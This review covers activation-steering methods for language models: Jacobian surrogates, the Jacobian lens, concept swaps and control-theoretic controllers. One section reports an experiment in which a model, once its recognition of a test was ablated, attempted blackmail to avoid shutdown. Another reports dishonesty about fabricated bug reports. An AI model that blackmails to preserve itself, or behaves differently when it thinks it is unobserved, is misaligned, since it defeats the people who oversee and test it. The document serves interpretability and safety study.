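Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. On GPT-2-large, the predicted and measured curves have nearly the same shape for every task, but that shape varies between tasks. On some tasks the gain climbs almost steadily towards the last layer, and on others it has a broad plateau or several rises and falls. Always steering at the last layer would therefore be wrong for some tasks, and the surrogate can be used to identify them without a sweep of trial edits.

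A correlation of 0.99 is less impressive where the gain rises steadily with depth, because a guess that later layers are always better would also score close to 1. Part of every gain can also be computed without a Jacobian. The residual stream carries the injected vector forward, so if the edit did not change what later layers add to the stream, the gain at layer k would equal the dot product of v_k with the final concept direction. Neighbouring layers probably have similar concept directions, which alone would make this dot product rise with depth. The tasks with uneven curves are better evidence, and a comparison with the dot product alone would show how much the Jacobians add.

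As with the influence scores of attribution graphs, neither correlation tests the size of the effects. The curves are also averages, with predictions from one set of prompts and measurements from another. Close agreement means that the average response carries over to new prompts of the same kind, but it doesn't show how accurately the surrogate for one prompt predicts the response on that prompt, which someone steering a particular conversation would want to know.

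Nettasinghe and Joseph call the improvement with model size a scaling principle. They suggest that wider networks may have steadier Jacobians, or that concept directions in these networks may line up better with the few directions an edit can reach, but they haven't tested either idea. The improvement holds across these three models. It isn't due to the surrogate covering a larger share of the state, since its 32 dimensions make up 4.2% of GPT-2's activation and 2.5% of GPT-2-large's.

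Depth may account for a little of the improvement, because small ordering errors lower a rank correlation less when there are more layers. If a prediction swapped every pair of neighbouring layers, the Spearman correlation would be 0.958 with 12 layers and 0.995 with 36. This effect is far too small to explain a starting correlation of 0.77, and Pearson correlation, which doesn't depend on ranks, also rose. A greater concern is that nearly all the improvement came between the second model and the third. Progress also varied by task, with some tasks predictable from the start and others improving sharply only in the largest model. With only three models and such uneven gains, these results can't support a forecast for models a hundred times larger.

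### Reaching a target with the least energy

The gains also tell a planner how to divide an intervention among layers. Write the predicted gains as a list h and the steering inputs as a list u. For small edits their effects add up, so the change in the concept score is h · u. Nettasinghe and Joseph define the energy of an intervention as the sum of the squared inputs and look for the cheapest one that produces a target change Δy:

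minimize ‖u‖² subject to h · u = Δy

Any part of u perpendicular to h adds energy without moving the score, so the best u points along h. Scaling it to hit the target gives

u* = (Δy / ‖h‖²) h

with an energy of Δy²/‖h‖². Each layer receives an input in proportion to its gain.

If three layers have gains of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and the target is 0.2, the squared gains sum to 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.21. Each gain is then multiplied by 0.2/0.21, or about 0.952.

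| Schedule | Inputs | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum energy | 0.095, 0.190, 0.381 | 0.190 |
| Equal at every layer | 0.286, 0.286, 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Last layer only | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| First layer only | 2, 0, 0 | 4 |

If the linear model holds, all four schedules raise the score by 0.2. The planned schedule uses 22% less energy than equal inputs. It applies some steering even at the weakest layer, because the first small amount of input at any layer takes very little energy.

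The planned schedule saved more energy on GPT-2-large. Equal injection at all layers, the best of the simple rules, often took two to five times as much energy as the planned schedule. Last-layer injection often took about ten times as much, and early-layer injection could take hundreds of times as much. The planned schedule used the least energy, or tied for the least, on every task and target.

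The fairest comparison is with equal injection, because much of the advantage over a single layer comes from spreading the edit across layers, which needs no surrogate. If all 36 layers had the same gain, steering at one layer would take 36 times the energy of steering equally at all of them. The advantage over equal injection depends on how uneven the gains are. When the linear model holds, equal injection takes 1 + (s/m)² times the energy of the optimal edit, where m is the mean gain and s the standard deviation. A ratio of two to five means that the standard deviation is one to two times the mean, so knowing the gain curve helps. The saving is a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 if it is measured by the length of u rather than its square.

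The surrogate supplied only the proportions between layers in this test. Nettasinghe and Joseph set the overall strength by trying different amplitudes on the full network and narrowing them down until the score reached the target. This procedure is sensible, but it means the energy results, like the correlations, don't test the predicted size of the effect.

A single backward pass through the full network also gives the same curve, with less computation. It yields the gradient of the concept score at every layer, and the dot product of that gradient with v_k is the exact gain of a tiny edit at that layer. None of the main baselines uses this method, which would presumably do at least as well as a 32-dimensional approximation to it. The reduced model therefore seems unnecessary for choosing a fixed schedule. It does add a compact description of the state between the edit and the output, which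 a controller needs in order to respond to measurements taken between the two.

Energy is a questionable measure of how gentle an intervention is, because it treats one unit of steering as equally disruptive everywhere, although activations differ in size between layers. If an activation had length 50 at one layer and 500 at another, the same unit would be a 2% change at the first and a 0.2% change at the second.

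### Beyond small edits and GPT-2

All these results come from the GPT-2 family, released in 2019, and its largest model, GPT-2-XL, was not tested. Current models use different normalization and activation functions and are hundreds of times larger. There is some evidence that the approach carries over to newer models. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) found that layer-by-layer linear approximations were accurate in several newer architectures, with similar Jacobians across prompts. It did not repeat the 32-dimensional gain test, so the scaling result from that test is still based on GPT-2.

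The edits were also small. In tests, their size varied from 0.01 to 0.5 and agreement stayed high, while the target changes in the score ranged from 0.05 to 0.2. Nettasinghe and Joseph describe the surrogate as deliberately local and recommend validating every planned schedule on the full network.

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez tested where such predictions begin to fail. At one site in layer 7, they injected two directions separately and together over a range of sizes. The response to a single direction mostly stayed within 20% of a straight line, and the error from assuming that the two effects add was also mostly within 20%. Both errors grew beyond that range of sizes. In a second test, they made a linear estimate of an edit's effect at a middle layer, injected it there in a fresh run, and compared the later activations with those from the original edit. The mismatch was smallest for moderate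 edits. It was larger for tiny edits, whose effects were hard to measure reliably, and for large edits, where the linear estimate no longer reproduced the middle layer's state. A surrogate that multiplies Jacobians through dozens of layers relies on such estimates at every step.

The most important limitation of the concept score is that it doesn't measure the generated text. A higher score means that the last token's final activation has moved towards the average for one class of prompts. This might change the tone of the model's writing, or it might not change even the next word. Nettasinghe and Joseph didn't evaluate generated text, and a method that raises the score efficiently might not change anything a reader would notice.

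Hong and colleagues do judge the finished output, though for video. They reduce the state to 64 dimensions and use local Jacobians to plan edits to the text embeddings that guide the generator. On Wan 2.1, the share of videos that GPT-4o judged to contain prohibited content fell from 36.9% to 14.6%, averaged over five categories of harmful prompt, compared with 26.1% for the best competing method. The steered videos were also less similar to the unsteered versions, averaging 0.61 compared with 0.67 to 0.83 for the other methods, which may partly reflect the removal of more harmful content. These results make it more plausible that a small linear model can support useful steering, but the method also measures activations during generation and corrects its edits, so the gain over other methods can't be credited to the linear model alone.

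Hong and colleagues choose their 64 directions by running pairs of prompts with and without the unwanted content and keeping the directions along which the activations differ most. These directions capture how the network's state varies when the prompt changes, whereas the Krylov basis follows the edits themselves. An edit can push the state in a direction that the prompt pairs never reveal, and the reduced model would then miss that part of the edit's effect. Hong and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that the projection may discard relevant directions if the prompts represent the concept poorly.

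### Golden's detached Jacobian

A different linear model of a single prompt reproduces the network's output almost perfectly. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, observes that many operations in a transformer have the form A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. These operations become linear if A is computed at the current input x* and then held constant.

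Golden freezes the attention weights and normalization denominators, as the local replacement model does, and also part of each activation function. Swish, x·sigmoid(x), for example, multiplies x by a gate between 0 and 1, and Golden freezes the gate. Differentiating the network with these factors held constant gives a "detached" Jacobian J⁺ for each input token i, and the output is

y* = Σ_i J⁺_i x_i*

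In a revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, the relative error of this reconstruction is below 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of double-precision arithmetic, for models up to Qwen 3 14B. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the same inputs gives a result far from the model's output.

For steering, the ordinary Jacobian is a better linear model than the detached Jacobian because it predicts changes, f(x* + δ) − f(x*), though it need not reproduce f(x*) when multiplied by x*. For example, if f(x) = x² and x = 3, freezing one of the two factors gives the linear function 3x, which correctly returns 9. The derivative is 6, which gives 6 × 3 = 18. But if we raise x by 0.1, the true output rises by 0.61, while the derivative predicts a rise of 0.6 and the frozen version predicts 0.3.

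For a function of one number, the detached slope is f(x*)/x*, the slope of the line from the origin to the point on the curve. The derivative is the slope of the curve at that point. The two can have opposite signs. At x = −2, Swish has a value of −0.238 and its gate is 0.119, so the detached model predicts that raising x by 0.1 will raise the output by 0.012. The output actually falls by 0.009, because the gate opens slightly and lets more of the negative input through. An edit planned with the detached model would therefore push this unit the wrong way.

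Exactly reproducing one output is also a weak requirement. In Llama 3.2 3B, the matrix for one token has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries. Even with a single input token, matching the output imposes only 3,072 conditions on those entries. Infinitely many matrices satisfy these conditions, and they predict different outputs for almost every edit. A single unedited run has no excitation, so a perfect fit to it can't identify how the output responds to edits.

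Golden's original paper describes the ordinary Jacobian as the local approximation and the detached Jacobian as accurate only at the input where it was computed. The revision replaces "locally linear" with "pointwise linear". Golden writes that the detached Jacobian will be extremely different a short distance away, but considers this less important for language models because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens, so nobody needs to know what happens between them. That is reasonable for interpreting a prediction, the method's main purpose, but steering deliberately moves activations to values that token sequences may never produce.

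Golden also tried the detached Jacobian for steering. The method computes the matrix at a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applies it to the embeddings of a new prompt, and mixes the result into that prompt's activations at the same layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge", and Llama 3.1 8B placed a "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon. The matrix supplies bridge-related content here and is not used to predict how the network will respond. Detached Jacobians tend to have very low rank, so they send most inputs into a few directions, and the procedure may work much like adding an ordinary steering vector. Golden presents three such examples as pilot results, without a success rate or a comparison with simpler steering.

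## Jacobians averaged over many prompts

An experimenter can use averaged Jacobians, one matrix per layer, for every prompt instead of computing new ones each time. The best-known surrogate of this kind is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic presented in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They designed it to show which words a model is disposed to output, and then used the same matrices to choose edits.

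### From an activation to a list of words

A small change to the activation at layer ℓ and token t alters the final-layer activation at the same token and, through attention, at every later token t′. Each of these effects has its own Jacobian. The lens is their average over all such pairs of tokens in a thousand text sequences, each 128 tokens long:

J_ℓ = E_{t, t′ ≥ t, prompt} [∂h_{final,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}]

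E stands for the average. To read an activation h, one multiplies it by J_ℓ and treats the result as if it came from the last layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm is the model's final normalization, W_U is the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The older logit lens omits J_ℓ, which amounts to assuming that every layer represents words in the same way as the last one. The Hugging Face article *J-Space* (2026) compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", "spiders" is at the top of the Jacobian lens in layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appears in the logit lens only after layer 26.

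Each token w also has a lens vector, its row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ:

v_w = J_ℓᵀ u_w

where u_w is the token's row of W_U. Apart from the normalization, the token's score is the dot product v_w · h, so adding some of v_w to the activation should, on average, make the model more likely to say w. There are more lens vectors than dimensions, so they overlap. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the set of activations that a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce when added together with non-negative weights. The J-space part of an activation never accounts for more than 10% of its variance.

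The lens takes little compute compared with a cross-layer transcoder, which can take thousands of GPU-hours to train. *JLence*, an independent reproduction on open models, computed the matrices for Gemma 2 9B from a small set of texts in about 20 minutes on one Apple computer. More text helps only modestly, and Gurnee and colleagues needed as few as ten prompts to get better readouts than the logit lens gives.

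In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or hold something the averaged map misses. In the last few layers, the readout just shows the next token. The researchers therefore make most of their edits between 38% and 92% of the way through the model.

A second limit is that each lens vector represents a single token, so a word that the model splits into several tokens, like "blackmail", appears only as its first piece, "black". Gurnee and colleagues partly addressed this by building vectors for about 12,700 whole words from the model's average activations just before it would say each word. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" with these vectors changed the model's answer about the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the lens vectors for the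 first tokens of the two names didn't change the answer this way.

### What averaging keeps and what it cancels

Suppose one unit of an edit raises the score of "yes" by 1 on one prompt and lowers it by 1 on another, perhaps because the second prompt contains a "not". The average gain is zero, so the averaged map predicts no effect, although the edit clearly changes the score on both prompts. If the gains are 0.9 and 1.1 instead, the average is 1 and the prediction is off by only about 10% on either prompt.

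Averaging helps with reading activations because it keeps effects that hold across prompts and suppresses those specific to one. A direction that makes the model more likely to say "spider" on almost any text reflects a general disposition to use the word, while a direction that does so on one prompt may reflect only how that prompt uses the concept. A planner, however, usually needs to predict what an edit will do in the current conversation, and the average leaves out effects specific to that conversation.

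Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, express the loss as a product. For a direction v of length 1,

‖J_ℓ v‖ = ρ_context × ρ_lag × a

where a is the average size of the response to a push along v. The two ρ factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the responses agree across prompts and across later tokens. In the example with gains of 1 and −1, a is 1 and ρ_context is 0. High agreement doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, though. Gains of 0.1 and 1.9 point the same way, so ρ_context is 1, but the average of 1 is badly wrong for both prompts.

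Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers that had to track hidden states. In one task, a key of +1 or −1 determined whether the model should read a symbol as shown or as its opposite. For an ideal predictor, ρ_context equals the key's average value, so it is zero, meaning complete cancellation, when the key takes both values equally often. In the trained transformers, ρ_context was well above zero in that case, and it was lower than the ideal predictor's when the key rarely or never flipped the symbol. The structure of a task is therefore only a rough guide to how much averaging will lose.

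They also examined four open language models, using Jacobians from a middle layer to the last. On new text, the strongest directions of the averaged matrix produced larger and more consistent responses than random directions did. But the averaged matrix's profile of strong and weak directions differed from those of the single-prompt matrices used to compute it. Skifstad, Yang and Chou found that Jacobians are similar across prompts, but they compared individual layers, and small differences at each layer can multiply over half a network.

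### Swapping, adding and removing concepts

To exchange one concept for another, say "spider" for "ant", Gurnee and colleagues put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix V. They then find how much of each vector the activation contains:

c = V⁺h

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the two amounts whose combination comes closest to h. Finally, they exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation alone:

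h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ(c) is c with its two entries exchanged. Take v_spider = (1, 0, 0), v_ant = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3.6, 0.8, 5). The activation contains 3 units of "spider", 1 unit of "ant" and a remainder of (0, 0, 5). After the swap, it contains 1 unit of "spider" and 3 of "ant", which gives (2.8, 2.4, 5). A plain dot product with v_ant would have put the original amount of "ant" at 2.8 instead of 1, because the two vectors overlap.

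The change equals (c_spider − c_ant)(v_ant − v_spider). A swap is therefore ordinary steering along the difference between two lens vectors, with a strength that depends on the activation. If the activation contains little of either concept, the swap changes almost nothing. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes double the change, which in the example would leave −1 units of "spider" and 5 of "ant".

The simplest edit uses a lens vector as an ordinary steering vector, replacing the activation h with h + αv_w. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the vector for "lightning" while it read the user's message. The model didn't say "lightning" until the point in its reply where it reported the thought. Across 100 concepts, it named the added one in most trials.

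Ablation removes whatever lies along a lens vector:

h′ = h − (h · v_w / ‖v_w‖²) v_w

Unlike a swap, it puts nothing in the concept's place.

### Changing an unspoken step

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks high in the lens at middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" at every token, the answer changed to 6.

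They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. A trial succeeded if the answer that fits the replacement became the most probable token. The success rate was 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the possibility that the vector for "ant" already contains some "6", so that the concept swap simply pushes the model towards the new answer. If that were the case, both swaps should work at the same layers.

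In a second control, Gurnee and colleagues started with a difference-in-means vector for each concept, much like an ordinary steering vector. They split each vector into a J-space part, which typically held 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder, then tried the swap with each part on 90 questions.

| What they exchanged | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the difference vector | 61% |
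| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The small J-space part evidently produced most of the effect. The remainder worked mainly by causing later layers to write the concept back into J-space, since holding the J-space coordinates fixed removed most of its effect. This suggests that much of an ordinary steering vector may be irrelevant to the behaviour it changes, at least for tasks like these.

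Results were less consistent when the same swap had to work for several questions. For example, exchanging "France" for "China" should change the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials on countries and in none of the 48 on numbers. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the activation, as expected from the formula for the change. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model either handles small numbers outside J-space or represents them along directions that don't match the lens vectors for number words.

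They also compared the Jacobian lens with the tuned lens, which fits a linear map at each layer to predict the model's output. The tuned lens predicts unedited outputs best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is less accurate than even the logit lens through most of the network. But the Jacobian lens worked best for editing on the two-step questions. Ablating one of its vectors changed the output distribution about twice as much as ablating the corresponding vector from either of the other lenses, and swaps using its vectors succeeded more often.

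### A concept the lens finds but the task doesn't use

A high rank in the lens doesn't guarantee that editing a concept will change the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish, with four kinds of task: name the language, answer a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. In every task they swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the tokens of the question.

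The model now named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into it. Across eight passages, the model's answers on the first two tasks matched the swapped-in language on essentially every trial, while its performance on the other two barely changed. The language's name appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four tasks.

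Because J_ℓ is averaged over many prompts, it is the same matrix in every task, and a planner can't use it to predict that the same swap will change one answer completely and leave another alone. To predict that, the planner would need Jacobians from the particular prompts, or a trial run of the edit.

### Removing the recognition of a test

The experiment most directly relevant to safety placed Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario as an email assistant that learns an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and the first fragment of "blackmail", but also words suggesting the situation was not real, such as "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues ablated the lens vectors for about 30 words of the latter kind, including "scenario", "simulation" and "testing", and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

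| | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The model still refused in most of the edited runs, often on ethical grounds, but the unedited runs gave no sign that it might attempt blackmail. Suppressing a model's recognition of a test can therefore expose behaviour that ordinary testing misses, and the same edit could cause harm in a deployed model.

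The ablation may have changed the model's behavior simply by stopping it from writing words like "test" in its reasoning, since what it writes affects what it does next. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, raised this concern in an invited review. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because about 52 of the unedited runs never mentioned a test and none of them attempted blackmail either. The ablated runs were also compared with unedited runs rather than with runs that had an equally large ablation of unrelated words, which would have shown whether general disruption played a part.

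Gurnee and colleagues ran another ablation with a better control. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when interrupted during a task and asked for them. Its average dishonesty score on reports about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even when nobody asked for a reflection. Ablating 176 lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection in the trained model raised the score to 0.22. The same ablation left the original model at 0.25, so it didn't make models dishonest in general.

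### Outside reviews and open models

Anthropic published the invited reviews as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache consider averaging central to the method because it separates what a model is ready to report from what happens to affect its output in one context. Their review is mainly about the parallel with human consciousness.

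Nanda's review is more relevant to steering. Nanda and two junior researchers reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, averaging over only 25 prompts. On some two-step questions, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, which makes the timing control less clear-cut for that model. Nanda also expects errors in the lens vectors to matter more for editing than for reading. An ablation removes only part of a concept, and an experimenter who strengthens the edit to compensate also amplifies the part of the vector unrelated to the concept. Nanda concludes that the lens is good at suggesting hypotheses about a model but less good at confirming them.

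*JLence* covers four smaller models, Qwen2.5 at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion. The readouts of unspoken steps and the swap from "France" to "China" both reproduced well. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the swap changed the model's answers for the capital from Paris to Beijing, the language from French to Mandarin and the continent from Europe to Asia. But it also changed answers about Germany, where the model had given Berlin a probability of 0.58 and now gave Beijing 0.72. The smallest Qwen model also failed the check on Germany, while the 7-billion-parameter one passed.

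The separation between reporting a language and writing in it did not reproduce on Gemma 2 9B. The swap from "Spanish" to "French" changed the model's answer about the language but also turned the continuation into French. Ablation was no more selective. Removing the 40 strongest directions of the averaged matrix reduced performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% for 40 random directions. Gurnee and colleagues had instead removed the ten most active lens vectors at each token, which brought two-step reasoning in Sonnet 4.5 close to zero but left simple classification almost intact. When the developer of *JLence* tried a similar method on the Qwen models, removing random directions still did at least as much damage. The developer attributes the difference from Gurnee and colleagues' result to model size, though the two studies also chose the directions differently.

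Anyone can now test this on other models, because Neuronpedia, a website for exploring language model internals, offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Its developers found that swaps in smaller models easily overshoot and need to be applied at fewer layers.

### Why successful swaps don't test effect size

A swap counts as a success when the right token ranks first. If the original answer leads by 5 points, an edit that moves the scores by 6 points and one that moves them by 60 both succeed. The success rates therefore show that lens vectors often point in a useful direction, but give little information about how far the output will move.

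Most of these experiments would give the same results if every entry of J_ℓ were ten times too large. The final normalization removes the extra factor from the readout. In a swap, the lens vectors would be ten times longer but the amounts c would be ten times smaller, so the edit would stay the same. Ablation depends only on a vector's direction. Length matters when an experimenter adds a lens vector, but the experimenter also chooses the strength α, and Gurnee and colleagues tried a range of strengths.

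The size of J_ℓ also depends on how one averages over tokens. After the last layer, an edit of 1 changes the final activation by 1 at the same token and by 0 at all later tokens. Averaging over every pair of tokens in a sequence of length S turns this into 2/(S + 1), as the developer of *JLence* confirmed numerically. For 128 tokens this is about 0.016, so using the matrix to forecast the effect on the current token would give a value too low by a factor of 64.5. Gurnee and colleagues' pseudocode sums the effects on later tokens instead of averaging them, which gives the correct value of 1 at the last layer. But at earlier layers it gives the total effect on all later tokens, not the effect on any one of them.

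In its one check of size, *JLence* compares the responses computed from J_ℓ with those measured after small edits in the four models. The error was between 0.5% and 2.1%, once the edits to Gemma 2 9B were large enough to avoid rounding errors. This confirms that the matrix correctly gives the average response to a small edit, but it doesn't show how close that average is to the response on a new prompt, or to the response to an edit as large as a swap.

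A direct test would use the averaged matrix to predict how much an edit δ changes each token's score, then compare the predictions with measurements on new prompts over a range of edit sizes. None of the steering experiments above does this, and the failed swaps suggest the predictions would often be poor. When a swap at normal strength failed, the right answer had often risen in the ranking without reaching the top, and doubling the edit produced 25 more successes. The best available predictor of success was how strongly the original concept was present in the activation before the edit, which has to be measured on the prompt itself.

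## Computing the steering input from a linear model

If a surrogate predicts how an edit will change later activations, an experimenter can use it to solve for the edit that produces a desired change. Nettasinghe and Joseph's minimum-energy schedule is computed this way once, before the run. A feedback controller measures the activation at each layer during the run and uses it to adjust the next edit. Feedback doesn't require a surrogate, so it helps to start with a controller that doesn't use one.

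### Steering as proportional feedback

The simplest feedback controller applies a correction proportional to the current error. Nguyen and colleagues showed in October 2025 that ordinary difference-in-means steering has this form. The error is the gap r(k) between the average activations of the two sets of prompts at layer k, and the edit is that gap times a constant K_p, the proportional gain.

For small edits, the average gap e changes from layer to layer roughly as

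e_{k+1} = A_k (e_k − u_k) + w_k

where A_k is the layer's average Jacobian, u_k is the edit, and w_k is a disturbance that collects what the average Jacobian misses, such as differences between prompts. Suppose there is only one dimension, A is 1, the disturbance adds 0.1 at every layer, and K_p is 0.5. The gap then shrinks until it reaches 0.2 and stays there, because the controller removes 0.1 at each layer and the disturbance puts 0.1 back. Raising K_p to 0.8 lowers the remaining gap to 0.125. Engineers call this leftover the steady-state error.

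Nguyen and colleagues remove it with a PID controller, a standard industrial design that adds an integral and a derivative term:

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i Σ_{j<k} r(j) + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

The integral term adds up past gaps, so it keeps growing as long as any gap remains. In the example, it can supply the 0.1 needed to cancel the disturbance even when the current gap is zero. But the sum takes time to shrink, so the activation tends to overshoot. The derivative term reduces the overshoot by opposing rapid changes in the gap. Nguyen and colleagues observed all three behaviours in a randomly initialized network with 150 layers and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Most language models have only a few dozen layers, though, so how fast the gap closes may matter as much as how large it would eventually be.

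The formula contains only errors from the current layer and earlier ones, so it needs no model of later layers. The feedback is limited because Nguyen and colleagues compute each layer's vector from training prompts, with the edits at earlier layers already in place, and then use the same vectors for every new prompt. Skifstad and colleagues point out that this makes the method effectively open-loop during generation.

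On 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, PID steering reduced the share of toxic replies from 4.17% to 0.51% on Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% on Llama-3-8B. Mean-AcT, which builds its vectors layer by layer in the same way but uses only the proportional term, reached 0.68% and 1.21%. The difference between the two methods on Gemma is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.21 points across ten runs. In Skifstad and colleagues' later tests, Mean-AcT did better than PID steering on Gemma, with 0.50% against 0.86%, and the two performed about equally on Llama-3-8B. The integral and derivative terms may help, but the evidence on real models is mixed.

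### From Jacobians to feedback gains

Skifstad, Yang and Chou use a surrogate to take later layers into account. Their method, published in April 2026, adapts the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a control design that goes back to work by Rudolf Kalman in 1960. It edits the last token's activation at every layer:

z_{k+1} = φ_k(z_k) + u_k

Here z_k is the activation entering layer k, φ_k is the layer itself, and u_k is the edit added to its output.

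The controller first needs a target. At each layer, Skifstad and colleagues take the difference in means between wanted and unwanted examples, such as benign and toxic prompts. They call its length μ_k and scale it to length 1 to get the direction v_k. The feature strength of an activation is the dot product v_k · z_k, and its target is

β*_k = λ μ_k

The user chooses a single number, λ, and the formula sets each layer's target by multiplying λ by the distance between the two classes at that layer. If the classes are 4 units apart at one layer and 20 at another, a λ of 1.5 sets the targets at 6 and 30.

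These targets don't correspond to fixed levels of behaviour. They are measured from zero rather than from the average of the unwanted class, so a λ of 1 matches the wanted class only if the unwanted class averages zero along v_k. The same λ can also affect two concepts very differently. When Skifstad and colleagues steered stories towards football and church at the same time, a λ of 1 put football in 61% of them and church in 18%. A λ of 2.5 raised these to 90% and 62%.

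Skifstad and colleagues build the linear surrogate by averaging the activations of the wanted examples at each layer and computing the layer's Jacobian A_k at that average. The Jacobian lens also uses one matrix per layer for all prompts, but it averages Jacobians instead of taking the Jacobian at an average activation. The two can differ. For the function x³ and inputs of 1 and 3, the average slope is 15, but the slope at the average input is 12. There may also be no actual prompt that produces the average activation.

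Write δ_k for the activation minus its target. The linear model then predicts

δ_{k+1} ≈ A_k δ_k + u_k

This assumes that an activation on target at one layer stays on target at the next without an edit, even though the formula for β* sets each layer's target separately.

The controller chooses edits that minimize a total cost:

J = δ_Lᵀ Q_L δ_L + Σ_k (δ_kᵀ Q δ_k + u_kᵀ R u_k)

Q sets the penalty for missing the target before the last layer, L, Q_L sets the penalty for missing it at L, and R sets the penalty for large edits. Nettasinghe and Joseph's schedule has to hit its target exactly, whereas this controller may stop short if reaching the target would require too large an edit.

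The best edits follow from a calculation that starts at the last layer, with S_L = Q_L, and works backwards:

K_k = (S_{k+1} + R)⁻¹ S_{k+1} A_k

S_k = Q + A_kᵀ S_{k+1} (A_k − K_k)

S_k gives the cost that a deviation at layer k will cause from there on, assuming the best possible edits at every later layer. The gain matrix K_k therefore reflects everything the linear model predicts downstream. When the real network runs, the controller measures the feature strength and applies

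u_k = (β*_k − v_k · z_k) K_k v_k

The number in brackets is the measured shortfall. The edit is proportional to this shortfall, so an activation that already meets the target gets no edit.

K_k and v_k are fixed in advance, so only the shortfall depends on the prompt. The method therefore steers each layer along one fixed vector, K_k v_k, with a strength that adapts to the activation. This vector comes from the surrogate. If every Jacobian were the identity matrix and the penalties were the same in all directions, K_k v_k would point along v_k, and the controller would reduce to ordinary steering with an adaptive strength.

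### An example with two layers

In a one-dimensional example with two layers, layer 1 of the surrogate passes a shortfall on unchanged (A₁ = 1) and layer 2 doubles it (A₂ = 2). All penalties are 1.

Working backwards from S₃ = 1, we get a gain at layer 2 of K₂ = (1 × 2)/(1 + 1) = 1. The penalty for a deviation before that layer is S₂ = 1 + 2 × 1 × (2 − 1) = 3, so the gain at layer 1 is K₁ = (3 × 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75.

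With an initial shortfall of 4, the controller adds 0.75 × 4 = 3 at layer 1, which leaves a shortfall of 1. Layer 2 doubles this to 2, the controller adds 1, and 1 remains. The table compares this controller with one that weighs only the next error against the current edit and so has a gain of 0.5 at layer 1. The objective leaves out the initial shortfall, which no edit can change.

| Controller | Edit 1 | Shortfall after layer 1 | Edit 2 | Shortfall after layer 2 | Cost |
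|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 80 |
| Looks one layer ahead | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| LQR | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

LQR edits harder at layer 1 because the surrogate predicts that layer 2 will double whatever is left.

Feedback helps when the surrogate is wrong. Suppose the real layer 1 multiplies the shortfall by 1.5. After the edit of 3, the shortfall is 6 − 3 = 3 instead of the predicted 1. The controller measures this and adds 3 at layer 2, which leaves a final shortfall of 3. Fixing both edits in advance would have added only 1 at layer 2 and left a shortfall of 5.

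### Whether one Jacobian fits every prompt

Computing new Jacobians for every token would be too slow, so the method relies on each layer's Jacobian being similar across prompts. Skifstad and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B by comparing 50 Jacobians at each layer. They scored similarity using the few output directions in which a layer responds most strongly. The score is 1 when two Jacobians share these directions in matching proportions and 0 when the directions have nothing in common.

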